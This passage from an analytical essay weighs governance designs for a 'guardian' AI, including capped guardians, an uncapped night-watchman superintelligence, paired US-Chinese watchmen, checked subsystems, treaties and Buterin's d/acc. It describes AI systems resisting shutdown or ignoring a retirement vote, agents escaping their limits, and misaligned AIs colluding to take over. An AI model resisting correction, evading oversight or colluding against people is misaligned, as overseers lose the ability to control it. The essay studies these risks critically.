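Anthropic has already had trouble deciding whether its models have crossed much lower thresholds. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It sought more evidence, including from an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

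OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Altman and Brockman propose requiring companies to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing before they pass the first threshold. This requirement is the most promising remedy for a guardian because it directly tests the ability that people could lose. Overseers could refuse any upgrade that made the guardian's decisions harder to follow, raise the cap in smaller steps when monitoring started to fail, and use Omohundro's proofs for simple limits such as those on hardware.

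A strict rule of this kind might stop an upgrade that the guardian needed to survive. It also requires a reliable measure of capability. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A guardian that learned to reason for longer could become much more capable without a change in its perplexity score.

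### Who holds the veto?

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders review each safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the training run. If three people each had a veto over a guardian's upgrades, someone who wanted an illegitimate upgrade would have to win over all three, but a rival could block a necessary upgrade by bribing or blackmailing just one of them.

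Vetoes cast in good faith can also cause a damaging delay. If ten people each hold a veto and have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a necessary upgrade, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Requiring a supermajority instead of unanimity reduces this risk. If six of nine members must approve an upgrade, a rival would have to capture four members to block it, and anyone seeking an illegitimate upgrade would have to capture six. Goertzel's open, international process would make secret capture harder, but it would probably also bring in more governments that wanted a veto.

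Raising the cap temporarily could help when time is short. The thirty-day emergency power in the MIRI treaty draft could be a model, but it only lowers limits. If overseers used a similar rule to raise a guardian's cap, they would need to be able to lower it again even if the guardian, now more capable, resisted.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report too. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. The extra approval is a good precaution against using competition as an excuse. For a guardian, it would be required for nearly every upgrade, because the usual reason to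 raise its cap would be that a rival was catching up.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

AI companies have tried to limit themselves while competing with one another. Their experience is a partial test of whether the people in charge of a cap would keep it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expected to carry out alone, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

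Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. It argued that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

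The new policy still requires delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a careless competitor close behind, which is the situation a guardian is meant to handle. Like the weak inhibition discussed earlier, this self-limit is strongest when the company is ahead.

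Some people thought the original promise had never been very firm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

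Events later in 2026 were more encouraging. In September, after its agents had repeatedly escaped their limits, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. In November OpenAI said its new requirements slowed releases but made it more confident that it could proceed safely.

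Anthropic slowed down too at the end of November, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

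These delays show that competition doesn't always make people abandon a limit, but they were short. At 6x a year, a rival gains about 23 per cent in six weeks, which would barely dent a guardian's tenfold lead. The companies were also slowing down at around the same time. OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, which is partly why it wants common ones. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a shared standards body by early 2027. That body might eventually authorise upgrades, but a secret project wouldn't join it.

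Anthropic ended its pledge by amending its policy, as the policy allowed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If a guardian's overseers could change their procedure for raising the cap as easily, they could avoid a difficult vote by changing the rules first. Amending the procedure should therefore be harder than raising the cap.

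## Would an uncapped guardian, several guardians or none do better?

If a guardian has no cap, nobody has to decide when to raise it. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an alignment researcher, proposes an uncapped artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the guardian. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. The ASI would do the same job among countries.

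If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent large-scale bioterrorism and block or audit any training run that might produce an AI able to overpower it. National police would still handle ordinary murders.

### A narrow purpose and unlimited ability

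The night watchman has a limited purpose but no capability cap. According to the essay, it "can and should self-improve", perhaps funding this by taking part in the world economy.

Removing the cap largely solves the problem of a shrinking lead, because a guardian whose methods improve as fast as its rival's stays just as far ahead. The guardian also has no rule against self-improvement that it might have an incentive to break.

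An uncapped guardian's growth lets everyone else build stronger AI. Suppose it permits other AIs up to a tenth of its own effective compute. The legal limit then rises as the guardian grows, so developers have less reason to work in secret. But a project that goes into hiding can now start only tenfold behind. If its effective compute then grows 10x a year and the guardian's grows 6x, it catches up in 4.5 years. The guardian therefore has to improve about as fast as the fastest project it hasn't found, which seems plausible for the most capable AI in the world but isn't guaranteed.

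The proposal assumes that people have more or less learned to train AIs they can trust. If they haven't, a night watchman with the wrong goals will keep getting better at pursuing them, with no cap to limit the damage.

Its goals also have to stay intact through every upgrade it makes to itself. For a 95 per cent chance that none of the 155 upgrades in the earlier 6x example introduces a serious fault, the fault rate can't exceed about one upgrade in 3,000. People would soon be unable to understand the upgrades, so they would test few of them themselves.

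One reader asked why anyone who could align a superintelligence would settle for a night watchman instead of building an AI that makes people flourish. The essay's answer is mainly political. The United States and China disagree about what a good future looks like, but both want to avoid wars and plagues, so they might accept a guardian that only keeps the peace.

But the proposed duties go well beyond keeping the peace. The watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, on the grounds that today's governments can't speak for future people and don't know what they would be giving away. It would also prevent anyone from using AI to entrench an authoritarian government, and forbid extortion in negotiations. Another reader called these additions ambiguous and unnecessary, and doubted that any major country would give up invasion as a last resort. The essay concedes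 that China might join only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan. Each addition or exception gives the watchman another term to interpret and makes its purpose less like the simple one meant to win everybody's support.

### Amending or retiring the watchman

The major powers would first agree on a written list of duties, like the specification an AI company uses to train a model. They would then need enough access to the training process to check that the watchman had learned those duties and that nobody had inserted a secret override. If a duty proved ambiguous, a court-like body could interpret it, or the watchman could simulate a chosen panel of people and follow what they would agree on.

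Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers. The rules wouldn't name the United States or China, because either might be unimportant in a century, so somebody would have to define a major power in advance. If the definition were based on wealth, the watchman itself could qualify by becoming rich enough.

The watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down outside this procedure. That protects it from a rival trying to get it switched off, but it also makes retirement depend on the watchman's obedience. If its goals had drifted, it might ignore a valid vote, and after years of self-improvement nobody could force it to comply.

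When the powers discuss the watchman's retirement, each country's bargaining position depends on what it gets if the talks fail. One commenter points out that countries today negotiate knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If the watchman bans war, something else has to determine who gets what when they can't agree. Existing property rights might do this on Earth, but nobody owns the rest of the solar system, so the founders might have to settle some of the hard questions that the watchman was supposed to let them postpone.

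### Two watchmen

If the United States and China can't trust one machine, each could build its own. In the essay's example, a Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American watchman would oversee everyone else, including China.

This reduces how much each country needs to trust the other's engineers, but it doesn't reduce how capable either guardian needs to be. The American guardian still has to find and stop the best secret project in China, possibly against the wishes of the Chinese government. It also has to keep up with the Chinese guardian. If one guardian's effective compute grew 6x a year and the other's grew 5x, the first would have about 2.5 times as much after five years, even if they started level. Each country would probably try not to fall behind, and the two guardians could end up in the race they were built to stop.

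The essay leaves open what happens when the watchmen disagree, for instance if the American watchman tries to prevent an invasion of Taiwan that the Chinese one defends. A commenter suggested giving them separate territories, so that people could move to whichever watchman suited them. Some watchmen might then allow AIs that others forbade, which the commenter saw as an advantage because it would prevent a worldwide tyranny. But this would be a serious problem if one of those AIs could defeat a neighboring watchman.

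### Separate systems with checks between them

The essay also suggests dividing the guardian's work by subject. One AI would protect people from engineered diseases, another would prevent unsafe AI, and a third would help countries negotiate. This narrows the range of skills each system needs. The one that watches for diseases, for example, doesn't have to understand AI research. But the one that polices AI still has to outmatch the strongest rival at hiding and fighting, which is the hardest part of the job.

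Another version copies the separation of powers in the American government. One system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the guardian's duties, and a third carries it out. The third system could be fairly simple, but the second probably couldn't be, because it has to understand plans made by a very capable system.

Checks reduce wrongful attacks but make it easier for a rival to escape. If the first system wrongly orders a raid in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and the second independently approves 1 per cent of wrongful orders, only one harmless site in 10,000 is raided. But if each of the three systems independently does its part correctly against 99 per cent of real rivals, together they stop only about 97 per cent. It is also doubtful that the systems would err independently if the same company trained all three on similar data.

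### A treaty instead

The essay proposes a conventional treaty as a fallback if AI improves gradually and people don't fully trust it. The major powers would build stronger AIs in steps, and each would let the others verify how it trained its AIs. Unlike the compute treaties discussed earlier, this one would permit progress beyond the present frontier.

A treaty requires less capability than the other variants do, because no single machine has to overpower everyone. Inspectors need to understand only the training that countries declare. The signatories would still have to find undeclared projects, but their own AIs would keep improving and might be strong enough to respond to one.

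One reader asked what a superintelligence would add to such an agreement. Countries can already threaten terrible punishments for breaking a promise, and this reader thinks they make few strong commitments because they don't know what they want to commit to. Powerful states could also have found impartial judges, but they have rarely submitted to them.

An AI might have an advantage over a human as an inspector. A human who searches a laboratory for a banned weapon can't forget the trade secrets he sees there, but the owners of an AI inspector could erase everything except its report on the weapon. Countries might therefore allow it to search more widely. One reader replied that people have good reason to distrust a government that promises to search for only one thing, and that governments are tempted to reuse such powers. The advantage would depend on whether the inspected country could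 verify the erasure.

### The case for spreading defences

Many people dislike the idea of one dominant AI. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, describes nine Twitter polls by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In all nine, most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let a single group monopolise it, even a multinational body. Clark calls the polls extremely unscientific but probably informative.

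Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means building technologies that favour defenders over attackers without giving more power to a central authority (*d/acc*, Buterin, 2025). He argues that the central authority is often the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. A guardian could make a similar mistake, and everyone who depended on it would then make the same one.

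Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this to a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He suggests that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by 3 and improved immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise have infected 15 others on average, they would then infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out.

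He also expects software to become much easier to defend, because developers with good AI tools can find flaws in a program before they release it. He would counter persuasion by giving people personal AIs that run on their own devices and warn them about manipulation. The attacker's AI might be slightly smarter, but it would have to fool both the person and their AI.

### What stops a secret project that succeeds?

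A guardian is supposed to stop a secret project before it succeeds, whereas Buterin mostly relies on making a successful project less dangerous. The project's AI would face computers that are hard to hack, people who are hard to infect or deceive, and other AIs that are nearly as capable. He doesn't think the defences have to be perfect, since an AI that was already in a comfortable position might be deterred by even a fair chance of failing.

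Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's computation by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Under his proposal, each industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week, and the permit would cover either every chip or none. If a rival's methods improved sixfold each year, the rival would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 1.3 years and a 99 per cent cut in about 2.6. A secret project with older or modified chips would escape the cut. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

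He also admits that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up. His plan, d/acc, therefore works only if nobody has the enormous lead that makes a guardian safest.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks a six-month lead would probably be enough for a misaligned superintelligence to win. He adds that careful companies are likely to be behind, since he expects alignment work to delay them by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because both the defences and an AI takeover would take years to carry out. They may be assuming different rates of AI progress. Six months corresponds to a 2.4-fold difference in effective compute if methods improve 6x a year, and to nearly eightfold at 60x.

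In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that AI systems would by then design most of the defences, and that if the best systems were all misaligned and allied, they could build defences that didn't work. Davidson suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI's list left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds, so a balance among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people.

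In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) is more hopeful about such a balance. He expects AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate, as countries have often done against each other. People could also learn from the faults of many different systems and correct them gradually, instead of having to get one system right the first time. He accepts that competition might erode the values people want AIs to have, and that the AIs might fail to coordinate. A coalition also has to notice the threat in time, which is harder if the strongest AI belongs to a secret project.

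Defences can help a guardian too. A guardian that stops 99 in every 100 rival projects has a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 200 in the earlier example. If the world's defences independently withstood nine in ten of the projects that got through, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to 82 per cent. However, Buterin also wants to spread strong AI widely so that nobody falls far behind, which would give the guardian many more capable projects to watch.

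### The options compared

People can raise the cap on the capped guardian in the table. In the first three rows, the guardian is assumed to have the means to use force.

| Option | What people must solve first | If a secret rival succeeds | If the guardian's goals are wrong | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped guardian | Goals that are safe at the cap, a cap that holds, and a way to raise it | The rival overtakes the guardian unless people raise the cap in time | The cap may limit the damage, but the guardian still controls its weapons | People can replace it while they can still overpower it |
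| Night watchman | Alignment that survives self-improvement, and agreement on its duties | The watchman may still be far enough ahead to win | Probably nobody can stop it | The major powers can retire it if it still obeys them |
| American and Chinese watchmen | The same alignment in both, and a way to settle disputes | Both may be able to fight the rival, if they cooperate | The other watchman may resist, or the two may collude | Each country can retire its own, but may be afraid to go first |
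| Separate systems with checks | Alignment in most of the parts, without shared faults | Much the same as for one guardian of equal ability | The other parts may block the faulty one | People can replace one part at a time if the others cooperate |
| Conventional treaty | Reliable inspection, and the political will to sign | The signatories' AIs have to defeat it | There is no guardian, but a signatory's own AI may be misaligned | A country can withdraw, though it keeps the AI it has built |
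| Widespread defences | Defences that work, from AIs that people can trust, before an attack | The defences and other AIs have to contain it | There is no guardian, but many AIs may share a fault | People can remove the defences but can't recall AI that has spread |

People could try a treaty or better defences first and build a guardian only if those failed. By then, though, more projects would probably have strong AI, and the guardian would need a larger lead over ordinary laboratories to stop them all. Building the guardian first would avoid this problem, but people could then try the other options only if the guardian allowed them.
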